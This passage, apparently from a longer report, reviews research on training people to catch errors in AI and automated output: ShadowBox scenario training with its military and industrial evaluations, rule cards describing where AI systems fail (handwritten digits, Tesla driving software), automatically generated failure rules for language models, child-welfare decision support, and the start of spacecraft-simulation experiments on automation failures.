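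Researchers should also retest people weeks or months after the course, with new material. People tested on the afternoon of the course have spent the day thinking about errors and have no backlog of work. They may become less vigilant after approving a few hundred correct outputs in a row.

Finally, the evaluation needs to measure how well people catch errors on the job, as airports do with covert tests. An employer could plant errors in live work, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a customer or patient, or have a specialist audit a random sample of approved outputs. The audit is slower, but it can find real mistakes that no trainer thought to plant. It should also cover rejected outputs, because a department can miss fewer errors by rejecting more work, including work that is correct.

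## ShadowBox: comparing one's judgement with that of experts

ShadowBox is a training method in which people work through a realistic case, commit to judgements along the way, and then compare their reasoning with that of experts. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the original version for a master's thesis in 2008. He wanted to prepare officers for events that few had faced, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein met him that year and later developed the method with colleagues at a company that now sells it. ShadowBox trains people to notice what an expert would notice, a skill that reviewers of AI output also need, although its developers did not design it for AI.

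With ShadowBox, a trainer collects experts' reasoning once and can then use it with any number of trainees. The alternative, having experts coach beginners in person, rarely works on a large scale, according to *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016). Few organisations have enough experts, and those they have may be unable to explain how they size up a situation or may be poor teachers.

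### How an exercise works

The trainee reads or watches a case that stops at several decision points. Each has a question and a short list of options, typically three to six in Hintze's version. The question may be which action to take, which goal matters most, which cue to watch or what information to look for. The trainee ranks the options and writes down her reasons. Klein and Borders trace the name to the small box in which trainees write, which forces them to decide what is important.

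A panel of experts has already ranked the same options and given reasons, and the trainer has condensed their answers into a summary. The trainee sees this summary only after giving her own answer. She then compares the two sets of reasons and writes down what the experts noticed that she missed. If the experts disagree and the trainer cannot resolve the disagreement, the summary includes a minority view so that trainees do not assume there is only one correct answer.

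Klein and Borders regard the ranking mainly as a way to get people interested, because people are eager to find out whether they matched the experts. They expect most of the learning to come from comparing reasons. One precedent is a 1950 study by Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder, who gave struggling college students records of successful students thinking aloud through multiple-choice questions. The struggling students had to work out for themselves, from the records, what to do differently, and their scores rose.

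ShadowBox also resembles tactical decision games, in which small groups of Marines discuss a written battlefield problem. Klein and Borders believe these games teach more than ShadowBox when a skilled facilitator runs them, though they have no data on this. They have also seen disappointing results when the facilitator was mediocre.

### Why experts may have to unlearn

The theory behind ShadowBox comes from Klein and Baxter's *Cognitive Transformation Theory* (2006). They argue that judgement depends on mental models, and that a person whose model is wrong needs to replace it. Adding facts will not be enough, because people interpret new facts with the model they already have. Klein and Baxter therefore object to the common idea that learning means adding missing facts to a storehouse, though they accept that this may be adequate for facts and simple procedures.

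Trainees need feedback to build a good mental model, but they can't understand the feedback without already having one. Until they lose confidence in their old model, they can explain away whatever contradicts it with knowledge shields, the excuses that Sieck and colleagues also described. Klein and Baxter think these excuses get harder to overcome as people become more skilled, because experts can think of better ones. They therefore expect progress to come in jumps, when people give up one set of beliefs for another. They suggest that the smooth learning curves in textbooks come from averaging many uneven ones. They also predict that trainees at a lower intermediate level may sometimes be easier to teach than those just above them, who have more to unlearn.

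In 2006 these were mostly hypotheses. Klein and Baxter knew of no explicit research on unlearning by individuals, but they could point to courses that seemed to use it. In one, managers spent the first day in a simulation of their own business that made them fail in the ways they were failing at work, and they tried again on the second day. Klein and Borders cite a later study of air traffic control instructors, which found that the theory's recommendations matched what experienced instructors already did. This makes the theory more plausible, but it does not show that trainees learn more when instructors follow the recommendations.

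If the theory is right, a reviewer who believes that AI mistakes look sloppy will not change her mind much when told that AI systems make mistakes, because she already knows that. She needs to approve a neat page, discover that it was wrong, and then read why an expert did not rely on the layout.

Klein and Baxter also cite a finding that continuous feedback from an instructor speeds up learning during a course but can reduce transfer, because trainees do not learn to seek feedback for themselves. This counts somewhat against ShadowBox, which gives trainees feedback after every decision, whereas a person reviewing AI output may go for weeks without any.

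The other influence is accelerated expertise, a research programme led by Hoffman on how to bring people to a high level of skill faster. One of its recommendations is "tough case time compression", which means giving people many hard cases in a short time instead of waiting for them to turn up at work. This is attractive when errors are rare, because a reviewer who meets one wrong output every ten working days could study ten in a week. But Hoffman (2013) cautions in *Accelerated Expertise* that for each of the field's generalisations about training, transfer and retention, some studies found no effect or the opposite effect, so ShadowBox needs evidence of its own.

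### The fire officers, the Marines and the lieutenants

Hintze tested his version on 29 New York State fire officers who had become lieutenants within the past year. His experts were 14 officers with at least 15 years of experience in the New York City department. All the trainees worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 of them saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, the trainees who saw the answers scored 86.9 for how closely their rankings matched the experts', against 73.6 for the other 15. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Hintze did not take starting scores into account, so the groups may have differed at the start. He also led the class discussion himself, and a less able teacher might not have got the same result.

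Klein and Borders wanted to know whether the method would work without a teacher. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, was looking for a quick way to teach troops to deal with civilians without antagonising them. Interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel had suggested that people who are good at this treat each encounter as a chance to gain the civilian's trust, as well as a matter of safety and completing the mission. Klein and Borders called this the "Good Stranger" frame and wrote four scenarios around it. In one, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children, and the trainee has to calm the situation.

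About 60 Marines took part in the first evaluation. One group of 29 saw the experts' rankings and reasons on slides after each decision. The other 31 ranked the options and wrote reasons but got no feedback. The Marines could not discuss the cases, and each group took about three hours. The score was the share of decision points at which a Marine's first choice matched the expert panel's.

In the second evaluation, 30 Army second lieutenants did the same scenarios on tablets, with feedback, in an average of 47 minutes.

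| Group | Agreement with experts, first scenario | Agreement with experts, last scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Marines with feedback | 46% | 59% |
| Marines without feedback | about 53% (inferred) | 44% |
| Army lieutenants with feedback | 48% | 58% |

Klein and Borders report that the Marines improved by 28%, and they use this figure both for the feedback group's progress over the session and for its lead over the other group at the end. The group did progress by 28%, from 46 to 59, but its lead was about 34%, at 59 against 44.

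Either percentage makes the change sound bigger than it was. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so a gain of 13 percentage points means that, on average, the Marines agreed with the experts on about half a decision more per scenario at the end than at the start. Eight of the 29 agreed with them less. Among the lieutenants, 20 improved and 10 got worse.

The Marines without feedback also seem to have got worse. Fourteen of them improved by an average of 17 points, while the other 17 Marines fell by an average of 30 points, which works out to an average fall of about 9 points for the group, from a starting score of about 53%. Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the groups at the start. The Marines may have been tired after three hours of reading and writing by hand. If so, feedback may have helped partly by keeping people interested, and the gap between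 the groups at the end may not be due only to what feedback taught them.

The groups may also not have been comparable. Klein and Borders describe the assignment as random at each of two bases, but everyone in the feedback group came from Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, while about half of the comparison group came from Camp Pendleton in California. They found no difference between scores from the two bases, which is reassuring, but it would have been better to include participants from both bases in each group.

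The lieutenants had no comparison group and all did the scenarios in the same order, so the last scenario might have been easier. Klein and Borders reply that some of the Marines had started with that scenario and others with the lieutenants' first one, and their scores were similar. Practice alone is also unlikely to explain the gain, since the Marines who practised without feedback did not improve. These comparisons make the tablet result more persuasive, but the gain was only 10 points in 30 people.

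### Agreement with experts as a measure

All three evaluations measured agreement with a panel of experts, so the results depend on who was on the panel. For the military scenarios, Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers did not fit the Good Stranger frame. A high score therefore meant agreeing with the three experts whose answers fit the view that the training was supposed to teach.

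Klein and Borders defend their selection by arguing that the five had extensive combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians, and so were not experts in that skill. Klein, Borders and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive skills training*, add that organisations often nominate people for their years of service rather than their skill, and recommend vetting candidates more carefully. This is fair, since a long career does not make someone good at everything the job involves. But the selection would be more convincing if Klein and Borders had checked the candidates' records of dealing with civilians before looking at their answers.

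Trainees might also have learned to give the answers the panel wanted without believing them. To guard against this, Klein and Borders asked trainees at each decision point what they would do and, separately, what they thought the experts would do, and scored only the first answer. Many trainees disagreed with the panel, which suggests that they were not all trying to please it.

Marines could still have made much of the gain by following a simple rule. A Marine who learned to pick whichever option builds trust would match the panel more often without getting better at reading a situation. Klein and colleagues later saw a similar problem when they wrote decision points around a mindset they wanted to change. The questions tended to have "right" answers, and trainees learned to game the exercise. They now start from a difficult dilemma and put the flawed beliefs among the wrong options.

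In a course on AI errors, the equivalent rule would be "doubt the machine". If the AI system were wrong in every scenario, a trainee who learned only that rule would increasingly agree with the experts. At work she would catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs, and her d′ might not change.

Klein and Borders acknowledge several other limitations. They did not score the trainees' written reasons, although they expect most of the learning to come from those reasons. The story does not change in response to a trainee's choices. Trainees choose from a list, which is a strong prompt. They also say it is uncertain how agreement with experts translates into performance on the job.

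The prompting matters most for detecting AI errors, because a reviewer who reads "the figure may be wrong" in a list of options doesn't have to think of that possibility themselves, which is often the hardest part.

Measuring performance at work has proved difficult. Klein and colleagues found that their clients could seldom say who was doing the job well, and the best substitute they found was supervisors' ratings. Detection of AI errors is easier to measure because it can be scored against facts, such as whether a cheque exists, rather than against a judgement of how well an encounter with a civilian went. A trainer could score trainees and experts on outputs that somebody had already checked, and choose the panel from the people with the highest d′. The panel's reasons would still be useful for teaching, but answers would be scored against the checked results instead of the panel's opinion.

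### Plant operators, caseworkers and doctors

The closest thing to a test of fault detection is a petrochemical industry experiment described in Montague's short news item, *Military training strategy improves operator performance*. Borders and Klein used ShadowBox with operators on a realistic simulator of an ethylene plant. The operators completed the scenarios faster and were 26% better at identifying the root cause of the problem. An operator's answer about the root cause is either correct or not, so this is a better outcome measure than agreement with a panel. But the news item gives neither the number of operators nor their scores, so the 26% could represent a few extra correct answers or many.

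Nova Chemicals, which runs an ethylene plant at Joffre, Alberta, has used ShadowBox alongside a related exercise in which operators diagnose a fault from a graphic or other information. According to Chemical Processing's *ShadowBox KO’s Chemical Operator Skills Gaps*, the fault might be a failed control valve or transmitter. A transmitter sends readings to the control room, so an operator who spots a failed one has detected false information from a machine. The company's training specialist likes the method because it breaks a decision into steps that new operators have not yet learned to separate.

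Studies of other occupations have helped Klein's team decide what to ask. Klein and Borders report that ordinary plant operators responded to alarms as they arose, while the best anticipated problems before there were clear symptoms. Nursing students learning to give medicines to elderly patients tended to see the job as "getting pills into patients", while highly skilled nurses tried to understand why a patient was refusing. Child protection caseworkers tried to follow the guidelines when the team asked which action they would take. Questions about priorities, and especially about which cues to monitor, revealed a much sharper difference between highly skilled caseworkers and the rest. This suggests that trainers should ask reviewers of AI output which line they would check first, as well as whether they would approve the page.

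The child protection work has grown into a library of 23 scenarios. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *A New Approach for Aiding Child Welfare Workers Has Surprising Roots* describes pilots in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania that aimed to get caseworkers to look beyond rules and procedures. At first, the trainers met resistance because they seemed to treat procedures as the wrong way to think, so Klein and colleagues changed the goal to combining procedures with problem-solving. A course on AI errors could meet the same resistance if it treated trust in the system as a failing, since the system is usually right.

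ShadowBox developed a version for student nurses called ExpertEyes, in which trainees watch a short video and click on whatever seems important. The company recommends this format for teaching people to notice relevant cues and slight anomalies. It would suit AI output well, because trainees could click on suspicious lines in a draft without a list of options to prompt them.

The most recent evaluations, from Scottish hospitals, measured what trainees thought of the sessions. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for doctors in their third year of training as hospital physicians. Groups of four to six watched clips of experienced doctors managing emergencies such as septic shock, discussed each clip with a facilitator and practised procedures on models. The programme ran 36 sessions between February and June 2025 and collected comments from 95 doctors.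 Many found the sessions less stressful than acting out an emergency themselves and valued the chance to discuss uncertainty, although a minority doubted that the videos added anything to an ordinary seminar. The facilitators noticed that trainees could openly criticise the expert in the video without the awkwardness of criticising a colleague who had just performed in front of them.

Doody and Vallance ran four scenarios in NHS Lanarkshire for anaesthetists in their final year of training (*Feasibility of Using Shadow-Box Simulation to Develop Socio-Cognitive Skills*), and 90% called the session "very useful". Neither hospital programme tested whether the doctors made better decisions afterwards. Both also relied on facilitators and group discussion, unlike the unaided training that Klein and Borders evaluated.

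Klein and colleagues now recommend one or two scenarios per session, because more can be exhausting and may limit what people retain. They advise against using the training exercises to assess staff, since people who know they are being judged stop exploring. An employer that also runs reliance drills would therefore do well to keep them separate from ShadowBox sessions.

ShadowBox's developers had assumed that trainees would match the experts more closely with every scenario, but they realised that what trainees discover in one scenario may not help in the next. To measure progress fairly, they now write two scenarios about the same issues, use one at the start and the other at the end, and vary which comes first. This tests learning better, but it does not test whether trainees can apply what they learned to a different kind of problem.

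### An illustration: a wrong recommendation from an AI system

None of these evaluations involved a faulty AI system. The following exercise is invented, to show how a trainer might adapt the method.

The trainee operates part of a chemical plant with the help of an AI system that recommends adjustments. At 2:00, a tank that holds 50 cubic metres is half full. At 2:40, the level gauge reads 40%, and the AI system recommends partly closing the outlet valve to stop the tank from draining. The trainee makes the first decision at this point, then sees flow records showing that liquid has been entering at 50 cubic metres an hour and leaving at 35. If those figures are right, the tank has gained 10 cubic metres in 40 minutes and should be 70% full.

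| Question | The panel's ranking, best first | The panel's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What would you look at first? | Flow records; the gauge's maintenance history; the alarm log; the AI system's confidence score | The recommendation depends on one gauge, and the flow records are an independent check on it |
| What is the most likely explanation? | A faulty gauge; a faulty flow meter; a leak | The gauge and the flow records cannot both be right unless liquid is escaping |
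| What would you do? | Leave the valve alone and send someone to check the tank; stop the inflow; open the outlet fully; follow the recommendation | If the gauge is wrong, following the recommendation will make the tank overflow sooner |

One expert disagrees on the second question. She would investigate a leak first because, although it is less likely than a faulty gauge, it is much more dangerous. The trainee reads both views and notes what she missed. She may have confirmed that the recommendation suited the gauge reading but not thought to check the reading itself.

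Two changes to the usual format would make the exercise more like real work. In some cases, the trainee could estimate the level from the flow records before seeing the recommendation, to practise forming her own expectation. For the second question, she could write down her explanations before seeing the list, so that the options do not give the answer away.

The exercise also needs a second version in which the AI system is right. The opening would be identical, but the outflow meter is faulty, the tank really is draining, and the operator should partly close the valve. Doing well on both versions requires checking the evidence, because a trainee who has simply learned to doubt the AI system will fail the second.

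A few scenarios cannot measure d′ reliably, and 100 would take 20 hours even at the lieutenants' pace of about 12 minutes each. A trainer would therefore need a separate test of short recommendations. The comparison group could work through the same scenarios without the panel's reasons, as half of the Marines did.

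## Rule cards that teach where an AI system fails

A ShadowBox exercise teaches people to read a situation as an expert would, but a reviewer also needs to know how the AI system tends to go wrong. In 2021 Mueller, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues published a guide to writing "cognitive tutorials", short courses that people take before they start using an AI system. A cognitive tutorial explains what the system does well, where it fails and how experienced users work around the failures.

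The tutorial belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a toolkit from Klein's company that Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, lists among methods of training. According to ShadowBox's *AIQ*, the kit also includes scales for rating how well a system explains itself. A trainer can begin with the Mental Model Matrix, which ShadowBox's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient* offers as a way to find gaps in what users believe. It has four cells. For the AI system that invented a cheque to close a gap in the accounts, they might read:

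| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Matches lines on the bank statement to entries in the ledger | Closes an unexplained gap with an invented item |
| The user | Can ask for a document number for every item | Takes matching totals as proof that the items are real |

ShadowBox gives the example of machine translation, which many people can use with little idea of why it makes mistakes. The company wants the toolkit to help people detect problems sooner and to get more people to adopt AI systems. These aims can conflict, because people who learn how a system fails may decide not to use it.

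### From a failure to a card

Anne Linja, who co-wrote the guide, tested one kind of cognitive tutorial in five experiments for her doctorate. *Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023) describes the method. Learners first study a one-page rule card, which gives a failure pattern as an if-then statement, with a likely reason for it. Below that are pictures of cases the system got right and wrong, and a number showing how often the rule holds. Learners then practise by predicting what the system will do with new cases. After each prediction, they find out whether they were right and how the rule applied.

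Linja argues that learners given only examples must work out for themselves which features matter, and may assume that a machine sees things as a person does. A one-sentence rule can direct their attention to the right feature, and they can remember it and apply it to new cases.

Her first four experiments used a simple program that reads handwritten digits. To write the rules, she compared digits the program had read correctly with digits it had misread, and noted two to five patterns for each type of error. For each pattern, she then counted the misreadings among 100 digits with the pattern and 100 without it. She kept the two strongest patterns for each type of error, which gave eight rules.

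One rule was that the program often reads a zero as a 6 if the writer does not close the circle, perhaps because an open circle looks more like the sixes it was trained on. The program read 78 of 100 open zeros as 6, while it read 60 of 100 closed zeros correctly.

A person who followed only this rule would predict "6" for every open zero and "0" for every closed one. Given 100 of each, they would be right 78 + 60 = 138 times, or 69% of the time. Someone who always predicted a misreading would be right 78 + 40 = 118 times, or 59%. The rule is therefore useful but far from a complete account of what the program does.

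The figures on the card also can't describe ordinary use. The program read 89.2% of digits correctly overall, an error rate of 10.8%, and both kinds of zero on the card have much higher error rates. The zeros probably came from a collection with unusually many errors. If half the readings in that collection were wrong and zeros are about as hard to read as other digits, the program would misread about 30% of open zeros and 7% of closed ones in ordinary use. The best prediction for either kind would then be that the program had read it correctly. The rule would still help a reviewer decide which zeros to check first, because open zeros would be about four times as likely to be misread.

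### Four experiments with handwritten digits

The participants were students on an introductory psychology course. For each of four sets of digits, every student received a different kind of training and then predicted how the program would read 32 images from the set. The program had misread half of the images, so a student who always assumed it was right would score 50%.

In the first study, 58 students looked at 40 examples from each set, without rules. They scored between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing. Examples of the program's mistakes helped slightly more than examples of its successes. Linja then introduced the rules.

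| Training | Study 1 (58 students) | Study 2 (51) | Study 3 (45) | Study 4 (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples only | 51–56% | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | – | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | – | 73% | 92% | 91% |

The 56% for examples in study 1 is not directly comparable with the 91% for cards and practice in study 4, because Linja changed the test in between. She reduced the number of digits, clarified the instructions, chose the images more carefully and, from study 3 onwards, used only images to which exactly one rule applied. These changes raised all students' scores, even those of students with no training. Study 3 gives a fairer comparison because it tested both methods on the same material. Students who had the card and practice scored 11 percentage points higher than those who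 had seen only examples.

Students seem to have learned at least as much from practice as from the card. In study 4, adding practice to the card raised scores from 85% to 91%, while adding the card to practice raised them from 88% to 91%, a difference that could be chance. However, the feedback repeated the relevant rule after every answer, so students who only practised also learned the rules, one case at a time. Linja suggests that the card may be more useful later, as a reference during work.

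The students who scored 91% did much better than the 69% that the rule for zeros could achieve by itself. This may be because Linja had removed awkward test images, and an image that clearly fits one rule is likely to be a typical case. Untrained students scored 74% without having seen any rule for the digit in question, which supports this explanation. The two rules for each type of error may also predict more together than either does alone, and students may have picked up further cues from the pictures. The gain would probably be smaller at work, where a reviewer has to deal with whatever the system produces, including cases that fit two rules or none.

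If students were equally accurate on correct and wrong readings, going from 74% to 91% would raise d′ from about 1.3 to 2.7. They would be much better at telling right from wrong, not just more ready to object. Linja reported only the percentage of correct predictions, although she had also asked students to rate their confidence on a six-point scale. She could have used those ratings to calculate d′ and the criterion directly. Students also took the test immediately after the training, in a session of about 45 minutes, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a month later.

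### Predicting what a Tesla will do

For the fifth study, Linja moved to a system that the public uses, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drives a car while a person supervises. Without a car or access to the software, she worked from 273 statements in drivers' social media posts from the six weeks after Tesla widened the software's release in October 2021. Two coders sorted the statements by type of problem. The most common type, with 71 statements, was poor use of lanes. She wrote two rules about lanes and two about the car being too timid at stop signs and turns.

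According to one of the lane rules, the car will probably drive down the middle of a residential street that has no painted lines. The likely reason given on the card is that the software treats the two kerbs as the edges of the car's lane. The driver may have to take over when another car approaches.

Linja could not work out how often this failure happened, because that would have meant driving down many streets in many towns. Social media posts can't show the rate either, because drivers rarely report an uneventful trip. The cards therefore showed a green, yellow or red traffic light instead of a percentage. A red light meant that a problem was both likely and dangerous. The lights are easy to read, but they combine likelihood and danger, which a supervisor needs to know separately. A rare but deadly fault and a frequent but harmless one could both get a yellow light.

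The 47 participants were students with driving licences and no experience of self-driving cars. Each learned two of the four rules and then watched 12 videos, three for each rule. The videos lasted 15 to 25 seconds and showed the road and usually the car's display. When each video froze, the student typed what they expected the car to do next. Students scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on those they had not.

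This is good evidence that the cards taught people to predict the car's behaviour, at least for a few minutes. Prediction is worth measuring because a driver who does not expect the car to drift into the middle of the road will be slow to react when it does. But the students did not have to intervene, and the instructions told them not to write what they would do as the driver. A real supervisor has to notice the problem, decide whether it matters and take the wheel in time, possibly after an hour without problems.

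The videos also gave the students help that drivers don't get. They stopped at the critical moment, and in ambiguous scenes Linja had added text or drawn a box around the relevant part of the screen. Having students watch unmarked video and press a button whenever they wanted to take over would be closer to real supervision, and it would produce both hits and false alarms.

The study also can't show whether learning two rules helped students with the other two, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Linja's hope that a few well-chosen rules will give people a general understanding of a system therefore remains untested.

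Students' average trust in the car fell from 3.07 at the start of the study to 2.87 after the training and 2.70 after the test. The training had shown them the car's failures, and the test then surprised them with situations they had not studied. Ratings of the car's reliability fell significantly, but trust in its developers' intentions did not. Lower trust may have been appropriate because the car drives down the middle of the road, but it is less welcome to a company that wants people to adopt its product. Of 13 students Linja interviewed, five said they were less likely to buy a self-driving car after the training, four said they were more likely, and four had not changed their minds.

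### Rules that expire

A rule card describes one version of a system. Tesla uses data from its drivers to retrain the software, so a later version might keep to the right on streets without lines but make a new mistake. A driver who had learned the old rule would then watch for the old mistake instead of the new one.

Linja anticipated this and proposed cards for experienced users that compare a system's old and new behaviour, to help them unlearn what no longer applies. She would leave out the practice for experts because she thinks they can update their understanding without it. None of the experiments tested this. Klein and Baxter give a reason to doubt it in their work on unlearning, where they argue that skilled people are better at explaining away evidence against what they already believe.

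Linja points out that cards are easy to revise. She prepared the Tesla material in less than six weeks, but that may be too long for AI systems that change every few months. Her sample rules for other products are already becoming dated. In one for ChatGPT, she advised users to break up a complex question because the system might not understand its structure, which was more of a problem in 2023 than it is now. An employer that uses rule cards therefore needs to put the system's version on each card and retest the rules after every update.

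### Software that searches for failures

Someone must discover a failure pattern before anyone can teach it. In *What Did My AI Learn*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues describe this discovery as sensemaking too, in which data scientists form a hypothesis about how a model behaves, then look for cases that support or contradict it. Doing this by hand is slow, so other researchers have tried to automate it.

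The best-known attempt began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 2022 study, Mozannar and colleagues showed people examples from groups of cases in which an AI system did unusually well or badly, and asked them to describe each group in their own words. Only half of the participants described the groups accurately, and those who did made significantly better decisions afterwards. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software write the descriptions. ("Onboarding" means training people on a system before they use it.)

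The software needs records of how people do the task alone and of when they rely on the AI system. It converts each case, such as a photograph of a road, into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then searches for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer mistakes if they relied on the AI system more or ignored it. The gain from a group is how many fewer mistakes people would make on its cases if they followed the rule for that group. A group must be neither too small nor too large.

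Next, a language model describes the group. The software checks the description by finding a case outside the group that seems to fit it and a case inside the group that does not, and the model then revises the description. In one example, the model first described the group as highways at night in various kinds of weather. The software found a similar picture of a busy city street from outside the group, and the model changed the description to an uncongested highway at night. MIT News gives a typical rule: "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night".

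The lessons resemble Linja's practice with feedback. A participant sees a case and the AI system's answer, then either answers or accepts the system's answer. The participant then learns which answer was right and reads the rule for that group of cases, along with how accurate people and the AI system are on those cases. At the end, participants repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022. About 50 people took part in each version of the traffic-light task. Some participants also saw the relevant rule on the screen as they worked.

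| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training on the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after training and with rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, rules on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, training raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. Linja's students came to trust the car less, but these participants accepted the AI system's answer more often after training (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%). They learned, in part, to recognise when the system was better than they were.

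There is weaker evidence that the rules themselves made the difference. Another group saw no written rules and practised with feedback on cases selected by a different method. They scored 80.4%, 2.2 points below the group that learned the rules, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Together with Linja's fourth study, this suggests that much of the benefit may come from making predictions and finding out immediately when they are wrong, regardless of what is on the card.

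Training made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people, and because the participants were much less accurate than the model. People who correctly suspect that an answer is wrong still have to find a better one, and these participants got only about half of the questions right by themselves.

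### Do rules work for language models?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam training had failed. They began by asking whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, and defined two measures for a group of similar questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

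Linja's 200 zeros illustrate both measures. The program misread 118 of them, and 78 of those were open, so the rule's coverage is 66%. It read the other 22 open zeros correctly, so the error ratio is 78 ÷ 22, or about 3.5. A pattern with low coverage is hardly worth learning, and one with a low error ratio would make people doubt answers that are mostly right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means at least one in three answers that fit the pattern is wrong, but they note that a hospital might want warnings about much rarer errors.

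They applied the measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. For GPT-3.5, five skills passed the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2%. (They left out one skill on which accuracy was zero.) So a user who learned the GPT-4o rule perfectly would have had no warning about nearly nine in ten of the model's errors.

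This is a serious problem for rule cards because, as a model improves, its errors may become more scattered as well as rarer, leaving fewer patterns that are both common and reliable. But two models and one set of problems can't establish a trend, and both models are now old. A trainer could accept a lower error ratio, but then users would have to remember more rules and check more correct answers.

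Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could find known patterns. A second language model rated how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25, and a 3 often meant the description omitted something important. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o a list of wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to 4 in several tests. Some of the rules in the 2023 exam training may therefore have been too vague to help.

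Finally, they repeated the exam training with a different outcome. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, decided for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI system. They then studied descriptions of the system's strengths and weaknesses, taken from the 2023 study, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating when the system would fail. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. People without graduate training in computer science improved most.

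The choice of outcome matters, because the same descriptions that had left exam scores unchanged helped people judge when to use the system. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the gain suggests. There was no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice. The participants were also deciding whether to consult an AI system, which comes before deciding whether to accept its answer. Someone could learn to avoid the system for arithmetic and still miss a wrong total in a report.

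Training made people worse at anticipating the AI's failures in some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, although it rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Each figure rests on very few questions. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seem to have applied rules to questions the rules did not clearly fit, which plausibly explains the declines. Linja's later tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because she had removed the images that were ambiguous in this way. A fair test of a rule card should include cases that resemble those the rule covers but fall outside it.

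Rules are also harder to apply to longer outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a language model's text can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Unlike a zero, which is either misread or not, a 20-page report may contain two false statements among hundreds of true ones. A rule such as "the system is weak on tax" would do little to help a reviewer find them.

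Rules about features of the output may be more useful here than rules about types of question. For the accountant, a card might read, "If an item closes a gap exactly and has no document number, the system may have invented it." The card would show one genuine cheque and one invented one, and give the share of such items that last quarter's audit found to be false. This example is invented, and none of these studies tested such a card. The card would at least give the reviewer something to check, and an experiment with planted errors could measure whether it helped her catch more of them.

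### When there is no answer key

All these methods require knowing which outputs were wrong, which is often impossible in child welfare. Some agencies in the United States use software to help staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. At one agency, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), staff focused on whether a child was in danger in the short term, while the software predicted much later events as proxies for risk. A prediction could therefore be accurate without showing whether the child was in short-term danger.

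*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) responds to this by changing the aim of the training. Earlier studies judged people's reliance on AI by comparing each decision with a correct answer. The paper argues that this fails in fields such as social work, criminal justice and healthcare, where no single answer matches both what the software predicts and what the person is trying to achieve. Trainees instead learn to weigh a prediction against their own knowledge. For example, a caseworker may have heard on the phone that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children, a fact missing from the data.

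A rule card could prepare people for this in a general way by listing the kinds of information the software never receives. Deciding what else to teach is harder. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes a project that involved child-welfare workers in designing training materials, so that they could help choose the goals, exercises and measures of success. The project was exploratory, and the researchers did not plan to produce a finished course for the agency's software.

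Without an answer key, nobody can calculate a hit rate for the decision as a whole. A trainer could compare trainees with experienced caseworkers, but the result would depend on which caseworkers were chosen, the same problem ShadowBox had with its expert panels. Some parts of a case do have definite answers, so a trainer can plant an error, such as the wrong child's record or an out-of-date address, in what the software uses and count how many people notice.

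## Practising with automation that fails: process-control experiments

In the experiments with rule cards, people seemed to learn at least as much from practice with feedback as from the card. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested a harsher kind of practice, in which an automated aid failed without notice. They compared people trained this way with people who had only heard that the aid might fail. The experiments appeared between 2006 and 2012, before modern AI systems, but the participants, much like reviewers, had to accept or reject recommendations that were nearly always right.

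### A simulated spacecraft with a fallible aid

The experiments used versions of AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that places demands on the operator similar to those of control-room work. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within a target range. The operator steps in when something breaks, for example if a valve leaks or a sensor fails. When software called AFIRA detects a fault, it raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. Some versions also list the actions to take, and the most automated one carries them out once the operator confirms the diagnosis. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right.

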